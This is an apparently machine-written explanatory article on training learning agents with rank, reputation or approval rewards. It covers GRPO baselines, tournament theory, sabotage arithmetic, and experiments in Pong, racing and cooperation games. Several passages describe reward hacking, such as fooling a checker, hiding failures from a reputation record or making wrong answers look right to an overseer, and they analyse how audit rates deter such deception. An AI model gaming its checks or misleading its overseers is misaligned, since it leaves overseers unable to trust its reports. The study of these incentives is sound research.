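# Training agents for rank, reputation or approval instead of task reward

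## Score, rank, reputation and approval as training rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure then adjusts the program to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play board games and video games, robot controllers, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

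The obvious choice for a training reward is a measure of how well the program did its task. But the reward can also measure the program's standing, meaning its rank among competitors, its reputation with those who deal with it, or the approval of those who review its work. Researchers who compare these choices want to know whether rewarding standing changes how well a program's skills carry over to new tasks, or leads the program to work against its rivals or mislead its judges.

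### How an agent learns from reward

Murphy (2024) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. The program is an agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually by giving each action a probability. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. When a language model answers a mathematics question, the question is the situation and the complete answer is the action. The reward is commonly 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and the return equals this reward because there is only one action.

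In REINFORCE, one of the oldest learning rules of this kind, the model first produces an answer. The rule then computes the small change to the model's internal settings that would make this answer more probable, multiplies the change by the reward, and applies it. Over many repetitions, high-reward answers replace the others. This works even if the agent doesn't want reward or know that a reward exists. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "incentivized" toward a behavior only when the training signal raises the probability of that behavior. Statements about what a reward "pays for" are best read the same way.

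When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment. Because they all keep changing, a move that worked early in training may fail later. Their rewards may coincide, as in a team, or conflict completely, as in chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Most real situations mix the two. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself.

A reward is a stand-in for what the designer wants. Murphy mentions a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Each kind of reward can be hacked in different ways, so it helps to ask what action would raise it with the least effort.

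### Four rewards and one example

Suppose three agents each attempt the same ten tasks. One agent solves 8, and its two rivals solve 9 and 6. An overseer, the person or model that judges the work, believes the agent solved 9. The agent also has a public record of 6 out of 10 from earlier rounds, and each new round counts for half of the updated record.

| Reward | Formula | What it pays | A cheap way to raise it |
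|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute task reward | own score | 8 | get the checker to accept an unsolved task |
| Relative reward, by margin | own score − average of rivals' scores | 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 | spoil the rivals' work |
| Rank reward | 1 − (rivals ahead ÷ all rivals) | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | bring down the leader, or gamble |
| Reputation reward | ½ old record + ½ what others saw this round | 3 + 4 = 7 | keep the two failures out of sight |
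| Approval reward | the score the overseer believes | 9 | make the tenth answer look right |

An absolute task reward depends on how well the agent did the task, regardless of others' scores or opinions. It can still be hacked, because some procedure has to compute the score, and an agent that can fool or edit that procedure can score well without doing the task.

A relative reward rises with the agent's own score and falls with the scores of others. OpenAI used one to train its players of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight. The training subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward, which made the rewards zero-sum (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In the example, solving one more task raises the agent's margin by 1, while making either rival fail one more task raises it by 0.5. Sabotage therefore raises the margin more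 for the same effort once spoiling two tasks is easier than solving one.

A rank reward is a relative reward that depends only on the agent's place in the order. The formula in the table comes from *ArenaRL* (2026), which applies it to several attempts by a single model. Here the rank reward and the margin are both 0.5, but only by coincidence. If the weaker rival's score fell from 6 to 0, the margin would rise to 3.5 and the rank reward would stay at 0.5. If the leader's score fell from 9 to 7 instead, the margin would rise to 1.5 and the rank reward would double to its maximum of 1.

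Rewarding rank also changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the agent has a second method that solves all ten tasks 60 percent of the time and only four otherwise. It solves 7.6 on average, so a reward for score or margin favors the safe method, which solves eight. A rank reward favors the riskier method, which comes first 60 percent of the time and last otherwise, for an average reward of 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the safe method.

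Reputation here means a record of past conduct that others can see and act on. Rewarding an agent for its record makes its conduct affect its reward for longer. Under the half-and-half rule, a visible failure lowers the reward by half the failure's size now, a quarter in the next round and an eighth in the one after. The reward also depends on which conduct others see. If the agent can choose which attempts to publish, it can hide its two failures, show 8 out of 8, and raise its record to 8 without solving anything more. A record can influence an agent even when the reward formula leaves it out, because partners who distrust the agent may refuse to deal with it, which lowers its task score.

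Approval reward equals an overseer's judgement of an action or answer. In the example the overseer has already credited the agent with one task it failed. Going back and solving that task properly would earn nothing. The only thing left to gain is the overseer's opinion of the tenth. (An overseer can also judge an action before anyone knows what came of it, whereas an outcome reward has to wait for events.)

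Agarwal and colleagues put numbers on how far checking helps. In the simplest version of their model, a "solver" receives a good payment when an auditor inspects its answer and finds it sound, the same good payment when nobody inspects, and a bad one when an inspection finds a fault. They also assume that earlier training has left the solver with some extra gain from persuasive but wrong answers. Honest work then pays better only if

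chance of an audit × (good payment − bad payment) > extra gain from the wrong answer.

With payments of 1 and −1 and an extra gain of 0.5, the auditor must check more than a quarter of the answers. Harsher penalties lower that threshold, but they also give the auditor less reason to check, since a well-behaved solver leaves little to catch. The model is simpler than real oversight, with one solver, one auditor and known payments. Still, it shows that the quality of an approval reward depends on the inspection behind it.

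### Rank as a reward, as a result and as an aim

People use the phrase "competes for rank" to mean different things. A rank reward is part of the training set-up, so anyone who reads the reward formula can verify it.

A ranking can also emerge among agents whose reward doesn't depend on rank. For example, agents might each be rewarded only for the food they gather. If one of them presses forward at every meeting and another always gives way, an observer can rank them, and a stable pattern of this kind is a dominance hierarchy.

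Experimenters sometimes rank agents without using the ranking as a reward. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) bases the agents' reward on total race time and a bonus for winning. The researchers found this reward a poor measure of which agent was better, because a slow agent may win from a lucky start. So they also kept Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. They used the ratings to monitor training and pick opponents, but not to reward the agents.

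An agent has learned to want rank if it will give up other things to keep its rank, even when rank no longer earns reward. This is a separate claim about the trained policy, and training on rank does not establish it, since an agent that wins races may simply have learned to drive well. The evidence has to come from a later test in which rank and reward favor different actions.

### Why a group average is not a rival

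Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a very common training method, compares a language model's answers with one another but mostly does not train the model to outdo others. The model answers the same question several times, say eight, and a checker marks each answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the marks are). It uses the result, called the advantage, in place of the raw reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the advantage as the value of an answer relative to its peers.

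The subtraction does nothing of the kind. A number subtracted from the reward in this way is a baseline, and Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard proof that it leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Pushing every answer up by the same amount is therefore impossible, and on average such a push cancels to nothing:

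average of [b × ∇ log π(y)] = b × ∇ (sum of all π(y)) = b × ∇ 1 = 0

Here b is the baseline, π(y) is the probability of answer y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The proof requires only that b not depend on the answer whose mark it is subtracted from. A baseline computed from the other answers' marks meets this condition because the model produces each answer independently.

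The baseline reduces noise in the updates. If every answer to an easy question earns 8 or 9 points, training on raw rewards strongly reinforces all of them, and the small difference between them emerges only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 8.5 immediately makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The group average includes the answer's own mark, but subtracting it has the same effect as subtracting the average of the other answers with a slightly smaller step size. That "leave-one-out" baseline meets the condition. Suppose three answers from one model get marks of 8, 9 and 6. The first answer exceeds the average of the other two by 0.5 and the average of all three by 1/3, which is two thirds of 0.5. This ratio is the same for every answer in the group, and for a group of G answers it is (G − 1)/G.

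That 0.5 equals the relative reward in the earlier example, and the calculation is the same. The two cases differ in whether the agent can change the number being subtracted. A Dota 2 hero can lower its enemies' rewards by attacking them, but an answer to a mathematics question cannot affect the scores of the seven other answers. The model also doesn't benefit from failing most of its attempts so that a few stand out, because the average update is still the one that raises the raw score.

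So if agents cannot affect one another's scores, a reward for margin gives the same average update as a reward for score. Any lasting difference between the two must come from agents' influence on their rivals. This equivalence does not extend to a reward for place, because a place is not a score minus a constant, as the gamble showed.

In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models play two-player games against copies of themselves and receive a rank reward of +1, 0 or −1 based on the result. Because moving first is often an advantage, the training subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of what a player in that seat of that game usually earns. The baseline makes learning less noisy, but the models would have nothing to learn without the reward for winning.

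The proof has limits. Han and Hu point out that the answers often come from a slightly different version of the model than the one being trained, and that engineers correct for the mismatch with a weighting factor, which they usually cap for stability. With the cap, the cancellation is no longer exact, and a baseline can bias the update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds another distortion when one counts only groups with mixed results. If the model gets a question right 5 percent of the time, a group of eight answers with any success has an average of at least 12.5 percent, so the successful answer looks less exceptional than it was. Neither problem lets one answer gain by making another worse.

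Some methods reward each attempt in a group by its rank instead of its score. ArenaRL does this, as does one version of the method in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), which is meant for tasks where no reliable checker exists and a learned judge's scores drift. The attempts are still independent and cannot interfere with one another. The weakness of rewarding rank is that the top-ranked answer is rewarded even when every answer in the group is bad. *From Absolute to Relative* acknowledges that relative advantages may sometimes diverge from correctness.

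### What dividing by the spread changes

GRPO's second step, the division, does change what the model learns. It gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) named this effect "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect for answers marked right or wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p, the division multiplies the weight on any improvement on that question by about 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a question solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5 or 95 percent of the time.

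*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the formula therefore gives the most weight to nearly decided questions and very little to contested ones. That is true of single answers. In a group with seven right and one wrong, the lone failure gets an advantage of about −2.6, while answers in an even split get +1 or −1. But the claim is misleading for the group as a whole, because by Bay and Yearick's formula an even split produces the largest total update for a given contrast between right and wrong answers. The seven-to-one group gets about 66 percent as much with the division and 44 percent without it. A unanimous group produces no update either way. From one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

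GRPO still rewards correct answers, not rank. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that plain REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the probability of a correct answer, while GRPO does so on roughly the arcsine of the square root of that probability. Both functions always increase with the probability, so a model able to answer every question perfectly would be the optimum under either. The two methods differ in how they distribute training effort among questions before reaching that optimum. Bay and Yearick saw this in a simulation with 6,000 very simple one-setting "questions", where the hardest quarter reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. They did not run the comparison on a full language model.

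### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To learn what a reward does, an experimenter should change only the reward and keep the starting model, environment and information the same, though any of these conditions is easy to break by accident.

In comparisons of rank and task rewards, the agent with the rank reward often sees a leaderboard and the other does not. If the two behave differently, either the reward or the leaderboard could be the cause. A better design shows the leaderboard to both agents or tests all four combinations of reward and leaderboard access. The training environment can differ just as easily. Li and colleagues observe that in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so the difficulty rises automatically. An agent trained by self-play and one trained on a fixed set of problems therefore differ in what they practice on as well as in their reward.

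The size of the reward also matters, because a scale from 0 to 10 gives bigger learning steps than a scale from 0 to 1 unless someone adjusts for it. Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning vary a great deal between runs, so one run per reward proves little. Murphy also passes on the advice to report the average of the middle half of the results with an estimate of its uncertainty.

Every agent has to take the same tests after training, scored in the same way, because the training rewards can't be used to compare the agents' skill. In any three-way contest without ties, for example, the rank rewards average 0.5 whether the contestants are novices or experts.

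A model has generalized, in the sense used here, if its absolute score on tasks absent from training is higher after training than before. For example, a model trained on games has generalized if it also solves more mathematics problems, but not if it only wins more games.

A useful measure of an agent's competitiveness is how much of its own score it will give up to lower a rival's. Win rate is not enough, because a more capable agent wins more often without any hostility. An evaluator can let the agent choose between solving one more task and spoiling three of a rival's, and count how often it chooses to spoil. Repeating the test with no reward for rank helps distinguish a response to the current reward from a habit learned in training.

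Deception is conduct that benefits the agent by giving someone a false belief. If an overseer credits an agent with 9 tasks when it solved 8, the agent may have deceived the overseer, or the overseer may have miscounted. To call the error deception, an experimenter needs to know what information the agent had about its own failure, what it did that misled the overseer, and whether the overseer's error increased its reward. The cleanest check is to stop rewarding the agent for the overseer's belief, change nothing else, and see whether the gap between credited and solved tasks closes. This check can still mislead if the agent is reward-seeking, meaning that it adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards, because it may still believe that the overseer's opinion counts.

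## How rewarding rank changes competition

Rewarding agents for their place in a ranking can change what they learn even if they cannot hurt their rivals, but rewarding them for their margin over rivals changes it only if they can. Simple arithmetic predicts what changes in each case. Economists studying promotions and prizes worked out much of the theory, and a few experiments with learning agents have tested parts of it.

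### When sabotage beats work

Suppose an agent's reward is its own score minus the mean of its rivals' scores, and it has time for one action. It can work, which adds 2 points to its own score, or commit sabotage, which takes 3 points from one rival. Work raises the reward by 2 however many rivals there are. Sabotage lowers the rivals' mean by 3 divided by their number, so it earns 3 against a single rival and only 1 against three. In general,

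sabotage beats work only if number of rivals < damage to one rival ÷ gain from work.

Here the right-hand side is 1.5, so sabotage benefits an agent only in a group of two. Under an absolute task reward, it would have no benefit, whatever the group size.

The group gains 2 points from work and loses 3 from sabotage, but its total reward is zero in both cases. A designer who watches only the average reward therefore cannot tell whether the agents are improving the group's results or sabotaging each other.

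Sabotage is less appealing in larger groups because the saboteur alone spends the effort to hurt one rival but shares the benefit with all the other rivals. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called it a "small number" phenomenon for this reason.

Having several rivals protects less against sabotage when one of them is far ahead. Suppose only first place earns a reward, the agent has 10 points, and its three rivals have 12, 5 and 5. Working would raise the agent to 12, which only ties with the leader. Sabotaging the leader would lower the leader to 9, and the agent would win. The other two rivals are too far behind to win, so their presence doesn't reduce the gain from sabotage. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) make the same point and conclude that the most able contestants usually attract the most sabotage.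 If every place except the last earns the prize, contestants do best to sabotage the weakest player instead.

Having more rivals also doesn't protect them from an action that hurts them all at once. Taking 3 points from each rival raises the agent's margin by 3, whether there are three rivals or three hundred. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a laboratory experiment in which sabotage worked this way, and group size did not affect how much people sabotaged. Similarly, a program that could slow down a server its rivals share could hurt all of them at once, however many there were.

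### Gambling from behind

A rank reward can favor a gamble that lowers the agent's average score, depending on who is ahead. Suppose a rival has 12 points, and the agent can either take a sure 10 or accept a gamble with equal chances of scoring 0 or 15. The gamble averages only 7.5 points, but it wins half the time, while the sure 10 always loses. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.5 for the gamble and 0 for the safe choice.

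If the rival has 8 points instead, the sure 10 always wins and the gamble still wins only half the time, so the same agent should now play safe. An agent tested against weak opponents could therefore look careful even if it would take large risks against strong ones.

Rank rewards can also make agents too timid. *TABX* (2026), a simulator in which two teams fight, gives a team +1 for winning and −1 for losing, on top of a running reward for the difference in the teams' health. The paper reports, without a measured comparison, that the penalty for losing often led agents to avoid combat. This makes sense if a draw has no penalty, since a team that expects to lose more often than it wins then does better by not fighting. *TABX* therefore counts a draw as a loss for the learning team.

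### Tournament theory

Economists call a contest that pays by place a rank-order tournament. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a firm would pay its workers this way instead of paying for output. In their basic model, two workers each decide how much to invest in skill, and a worker's output is that skill plus luck. Whoever produces more gets the larger prize, regardless of the margin. Each worker weighs the cost of a little more skill against the extra chance of winning, and for two equal workers the best choice satisfies

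(larger prize − smaller prize) × g(0) = marginal cost of skill.

The term g(0) is how much one more unit of skill raises the chance of winning an even match. It is smaller when luck plays a larger part. Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes and on luck. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter but doesn't make anyone work harder.

Suppose each unit of output sells for 2, skill costs half its square, and each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A worker paid 2 per unit of output will invest up to a skill level of 2. In the tournament, g(0), the density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck, is about 0.28, so a prize gap of about 7.1 leads to the same skill level. The firm breaks even if the prizes are roughly 7.5 and 0.5, although the two workers are equally good. If the standard deviation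 of luck doubled, the gap would have to double too.

Paying by rank does not in itself make people work harder than paying for output. Lazear and Rosen proved that when workers don't mind risk and firms compete to hire them, both schemes produce the same effort. A bonus for beating a fixed standard can too. They argue that ranking is better when it is cheaper for a firm to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. They contrast salespeople, whose sales are easy to count, with executives, whose contribution is not. A judge who can tell which of two essays is better, but can't reliably score either, is in the same position as a firm assessing executives.

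Ranking also removes the effect of luck that affects everyone equally. If an exam is unusually hard, all the scores fall but the order stays the same. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that relative pay can therefore suit cautious employees whose results tend to rise and fall together.

Ranking works poorly when the contestants are unequal. In the numerical example, if one worker is 3 units of skill ahead, an extra unit raises either worker's chance of winning by only about a tenth as much as it would in an even match. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) derives the same pattern in a related model, where both sides reduce their effort as the gap in ability widens. The stronger contestants in the study did not follow this prediction. One explanation the paper offers is that they did not foresee that the weaker side would ease off.

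Handicaps can even out a contest, and Lazear and Rosen show that they can let workers of unequal ability compete efficiently when everyone's ability is known. But a closer contest also gives contestants more reason to interfere with one another. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in British horse racing, giving the best horses extra weight made them less likely to win, and jockeys also bumped and blocked one another more often.

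The theory leaves out the choice between a safe and a risky method. In the working-paper version, also titled *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1979) set aside the case in which workers can influence how variable their output is. Extra luck leaves two equal workers with even chances, so the omission matters little if they care only about average pay. But learning agents can often choose a riskier method and will sometimes be behind, so for them it matters a great deal. By the formula above, extra luck also weakens the incentive to acquire skill.

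### What people do in tournaments

A wider prize gap makes winning more valuable, which increases the incentive to use any method of winning, including sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the condition for sabotage the same form as the condition for effort. A contestant increases sabotage until the added chance of winning, multiplied by the prize gap, equals the added cost. A designer who widens the gap to get more work should therefore expect more sabotage too, unless sabotage is impossible or very costly.

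After the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls, according to one study that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe. Laboratory experiments have also found more sabotage when the gap between prizes was wider. There is little evidence from ordinary workplaces because saboteurs rarely leave records, but a survey of Australian employees found that people helped their colleagues less when pay depended on relative performance.

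The threat of sabotage can reduce effort before any sabotage occurs. In three-person experiments with several rounds, players who led going into the final round suffered more sabotage, and players who foresaw this worked less in the early rounds. Hiding the intermediate standings restored some of the early effort without changing the prizes.

Information can matter even without prizes. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which everyone received a fixed wage. Telling participants how they ranked improved their performance significantly. When participants could also spend resources to spoil one another's results, some did so, and effort fell well below what ranking alone had produced. Rank can therefore change human behavior without entering anyone's pay at all. (Whether language models respond to a stated ranking in the same way is a separate matter from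 how they respond to training on one.)

### A ranking that serves its designer

Alasseur, Bayraktar and colleagues (2022), in *A Rank-Based Reward between a Principal and a Field of Agents*, designed a ranking in which most of these problems disappear. French electricity retailers must obtain a set quantity of energy-saving certificates or pay a penalty, so they have a reason to pay customers to use less power. In the model, the retailer sorts households into groups with similar heating and composition. Each household then receives

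reward = bonus for its rank within the group − price × electricity used.

The household that uses the least gets the largest bonus. The bonus also scales with the group's normal consumption, because a large user may need a larger payment to change its habits.

A household in this model cannot raise its neighbors' consumption, so it cannot sabotage them. Each group is so large that a single rival hardly affects anyone's rank, and the sorting keeps the contests fairly even. Alasseur and colleagues prove that a random shock shared by everyone, such as weather, moves the whole distribution of consumption without changing its shape.

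In a calculation using realistic data on the French market, the ranking meets the regulator's savings target with bonuses similar to those retailers already offer. The calculation relies on the model's assumptions about how households respond to money, and no real households took part. The formula also still includes the ordinary bill, so every household has a reason to save whatever its rank. The behavioral research that motivated the design found that comparisons with other customers reduced consumption by about 6 percent and that large payments for reaching a target reduced it by about 8 percent. Neither figure comes from a test of a bonus based on rank.

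### Changing the payoff in Pong

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) reports the cleanest experiment with learning agents that changes only a competitive payoff, and one of the oldest. Pairs of agents learned to play Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each agent saw only the screen and learned separately, using a neural network that estimated the future reward of each possible move.

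The researchers varied the reward in Pong for getting the ball past the opponent from +1 to −1 in nine steps, while a player that missed the ball always received −1. At +1 the game is ordinary zero-sum Pong. At −1 both players lose a point whenever either one misses, so their interests coincide. The game, the learning method and the length of training stayed the same.

| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
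|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (competitive) | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (cooperative) | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents served quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls. The cooperative agents hit it straight across, and sometimes both settled at the top edge of the screen and kept a rally going indefinitely. Staying at the edge helped because the agents were programmed to take occasional random actions, which could move an agent there in only one direction.

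Rallies lengthened abruptly, from about 6 hits to about 400, between rewards of −0.5 and −0.75. The averages at the cooperative end vary widely because only some rallies reached the stable pattern. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which uses this study to illustrate fully competitive games, states that competitive play has fewer paddle hits per point than other settings. The figures support this only in comparison with the two most cooperative settings. Most of the intermediate pairs had shorter rallies than the fully competitive pair.

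The serving times show a kind of reward hacking. After a point, the player that scored has to restart the game. If it never chooses to, a random action does so after roughly 400 frames. Every pair whose reward for scoring was zero or negative waited about that long or longer. These agents could only lose reward by playing, so they learned not to restart. Tampuu and colleagues wanted the cooperative pair to keep the ball in play, but the pair got part of its reward by not serving.

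The middle row is the most useful for comparing relative and absolute rewards. With a scoring reward of 0, an agent loses a point for its own misses and gains nothing from its opponent's. This is closer to an absolute task reward than either extreme, although the opponent's shots still affect how often the agent misses. The pair trained with this reward had shorter rallies than the competitive pair, which could be because its returns were worse or because its shots were harder to return. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, since each agent played only its own training partner. A match between the two pairs would have helped to show whether competition produced better players. The averages also come from ten games per trained pair, so they are little guide to how much the results would differ if the training were repeated.

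### Racing agents

Racing agents can win in ways other than driving fast. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* considers rewarding agents only for winning but rejects the idea, arguing that such a reward arrives too rarely to learn from, makes training unstable, and encourages agents to focus on interfering with each other.

They instead froze a program that had been trained alone to minimize race time, then trained a second module to adjust the program's decisions about fuel, battery use and pit stops. On each lap, the module's reward equaled its car's lead over the opponent in time, which was negative when the car trailed. The module also received a bonus for finishing ahead.

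The two cars' interests are directly opposed, although the designers describe the result as a non-zero-sum game. One car's gap is exactly the other's lead, and only one car gets the winning bonus, so the two rewards always add up to the same amount. Delaying the rival by one second therefore raises a car's reward as much as going one second faster. The reward does give more frequent feedback than a reward for winning. The simulation, rather than the reward, limits interference, because the cars affect each other only when one follows closely in the other's disturbed air.

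The trained agents learned tactics that depend on an opponent. In one race, the agent that started behind changed its tires on lap 19, used the fresh tires and the fuel it had saved to close the gap, and came out ahead when its rival stopped on lap 22. It won the roughly 90-minute race by 12.8 seconds. When the race was already lost, the losing agent made another stop to protect its race time, which it would have had no reason to do if it had been rewarded only for winning.

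Each of the top four agents also finished faster than the original program when starting behind a copy of that program. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the new agents also had an extra module, more training and information about the opponent. Their race times changed little from one opponent to another, so there is no sign that they gave up much speed to slow a rival.

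Drone racing offers a more direct comparison. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, gave a drone 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it from behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt turns. They trained two drones together on this reward and one drone alone on the same formula. A drone with no rival is in effect always leading, so the formula gives it an absolute reward for gates and laps.

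Two other drones learned from a more traditional reward, which they earned at every moment for getting closer to the next gate. One trained alone, and the other trained with a rival and earned an extra reward for overtaking. The researchers raced every pair of policies 50 times in simulation on two tracks, with and without obstacles.

The drones trained to race each other won an average of 91 percent of their contests. On the simpler track without obstacles, they won 62 percent against the drone trained alone with the same formula. The difference was larger with obstacles. The drone trained alone finished 98 percent of its three-lap runs on the simpler track with obstacles but none on the harder one, while the competitively trained drone could race on both. Completing a course doesn't depend on beating a rival, so the benefit of competitive training went beyond learning to beat a particular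 opponent.

Adding a competitive term did not help every reward. The drone rewarded for progress and overtaking often lost more races than the one rewarded for progress alone, and both failed on the obstacle courses. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the two continuous rewards were hard to balance. A competitive term can apparently make training worse when the rest of the reward already encourages unhelpful behavior.

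The agents also took risks and obstructed rivals when this was likely to increase their reward. On the harder track, the competitive drone reached 9.9 meters per second while its rival was still flying, and crossed the final gate at 8.3. After the rival crashed, the competitive drone's top speed fell to 8.7 and its speed at the final gate to 5.4, because the rival could no longer take the remaining rewards. In a race between real drones, the leader took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward had no term for blocking, but blocking helps a drone win when it has only one rival.

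The experiment changes the presence of a rival together with the reward's dependence on one. A drone that trains beside another also meets more varied situations, which could improve its flying even if neither drone cared who was ahead. Separating the two explanations would require another pair that shared a track while each earned the same amount per gate regardless of position. The tests of lap time and completed runs covered only the drones trained alone, so the evidence for the competitive drones consists mainly of races. (They also lost less speed than the progress-trained drone in moving from simulation to real flight, a form of transfer that is different from carrying skills over to a new task.)

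Competition can also draw agents toward the same prize. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) adds a bonus based on how agents rank against one another. In one test, four agents started near four rooms of dots, with the most dots in the lower room and only 17 steps to collect them. Two of the agents trained with the ranking bonus went to the lower room, which was the best arrangement, while agents trained with a rival method went one to each room. Sending a second agent to the lower room helped only because it held too many dots for one agent to collect. The test compared two different algorithms, so it does not isolate the effect of the ranking bonus.

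### Agents that dislike inequality

A designer can also make agents care about one another's scores in order to help them cooperate. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a reward that falls when payoffs are unequal:

reward = own payoff − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which the agent is ahead.

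A rival that is not ahead counts as zero in the α average, and a rival that is not behind counts as zero in the β average. The researchers liken the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Because agents in their games earn payoffs at different moments, the researchers compare running totals in which older payoffs count for less over time.

This formula is closely related to the competitive rewards above. Setting α to 1 and β to −1 turns it into the agent's own payoff plus its margin over the others. A relative reward therefore combines envy with a reward for being ahead, whereas guilt penalizes being ahead.

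Hughes and colleagues tested both forms in groups of five. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Every agent benefits when the waste is cleared, but does better if another agent clears it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once it is stripped bare. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, which eventually ruins the patch for all. Agents in both games could fire a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Agents rewarded only for their own payoff failed to reach a good outcome in either game.

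In Cleanup, when every agent had guilt, two agents regularly cleared waste and the group collected many more apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by clearing waste, because this creates apples for others. Envy did not bring this improvement, because fining an agent that refuses to clean does not make cleaning more rewarding.

In Harvest, envy helped more than guilt. One envious agent among five was enough to teach the others to hold back, because it fined agents that took too much. Guilt helped only slightly, because an agent's lead depends on the changing arrangement of apples, so guilt is an unreliable signal of when to stop picking.

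Timing was essential to both effects. Ordinary agents in these games have trouble connecting a greedy act with harm that arrives much later. Guilt and envy arise as soon as one agent pulls ahead, so they provide an early signal. Delaying that signal eliminated the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and stopped envious agents in Harvest from policing effectively.

The fines help explain why envy promoted cooperation, even though it is also part of a competitive reward. If an agent's reward is its own payoff minus the others' average, issuing a fine loses the agent 1 point but lowers the average of its four rivals by 12.5, so fining anyone at any time raises its reward. An envious agent gains only by fining someone who is ahead of it. In Harvest, the agents that are ahead are often the ones taking too much, so envy led agents to use the beam to punish overharvesting.

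Hughes and colleagues report that fines from this policing used up huge amounts of the group's payoff in Harvest, even as the agents picked apples more sustainably. Envy also led agents to destroy apples in a simpler game, where one player started with twice as many apples and the other could press a button to remove them. Envious agents pressed the button although it gained them no apples, while agents without social preferences ignored it.

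Agents with guilt cooperated without such waste, but agents without it could exploit them. In Cleanup, guilt worked only when a large share of the group had it, because an agent without it could stay in the orchard and eat the apples that the others' cleaning produced.

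## Whether training to win carries over to other tasks

The racing drones had both a competitive reward and a changing opponent, and either could explain why they flew better than a drone trained alone. Some researchers remove the opponent and reward an agent for beating a standard, such as its own recent scores. Others train language models to win games and then test them on mathematics and science questions.

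### Beating one's own recent scores

Self-play gives a learner an opponent of about its own strength. Against a much weaker opponent the learner wins whatever it does, and against a much stronger one it always loses, so it can't tell from the result which moves were good. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) wanted the same benefit for problems with only one player. Their example was bin packing, in which a program arranges boxes to fit in the smallest possible container. A perfect packing scores 1, and wasted space lowers the score.

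The program keeps its last 250 scores and sets a threshold at some percentile of them, for example the 75th. Each new solution then earns

- +1 if its score is above the threshold, or is a perfect 1
- −1 if its score is below the threshold
- +1 or −1 at random if its score equals the threshold and is less than 1.

The random tie-break keeps the program from settling for its current score. Suppose all its recent solutions scored 0.9, so the threshold is also 0.9. If ties always earned +1, the program could collect the full reward forever without improving. With a fair coin toss, another 0.9 earns zero on average, and anything better earns +1.

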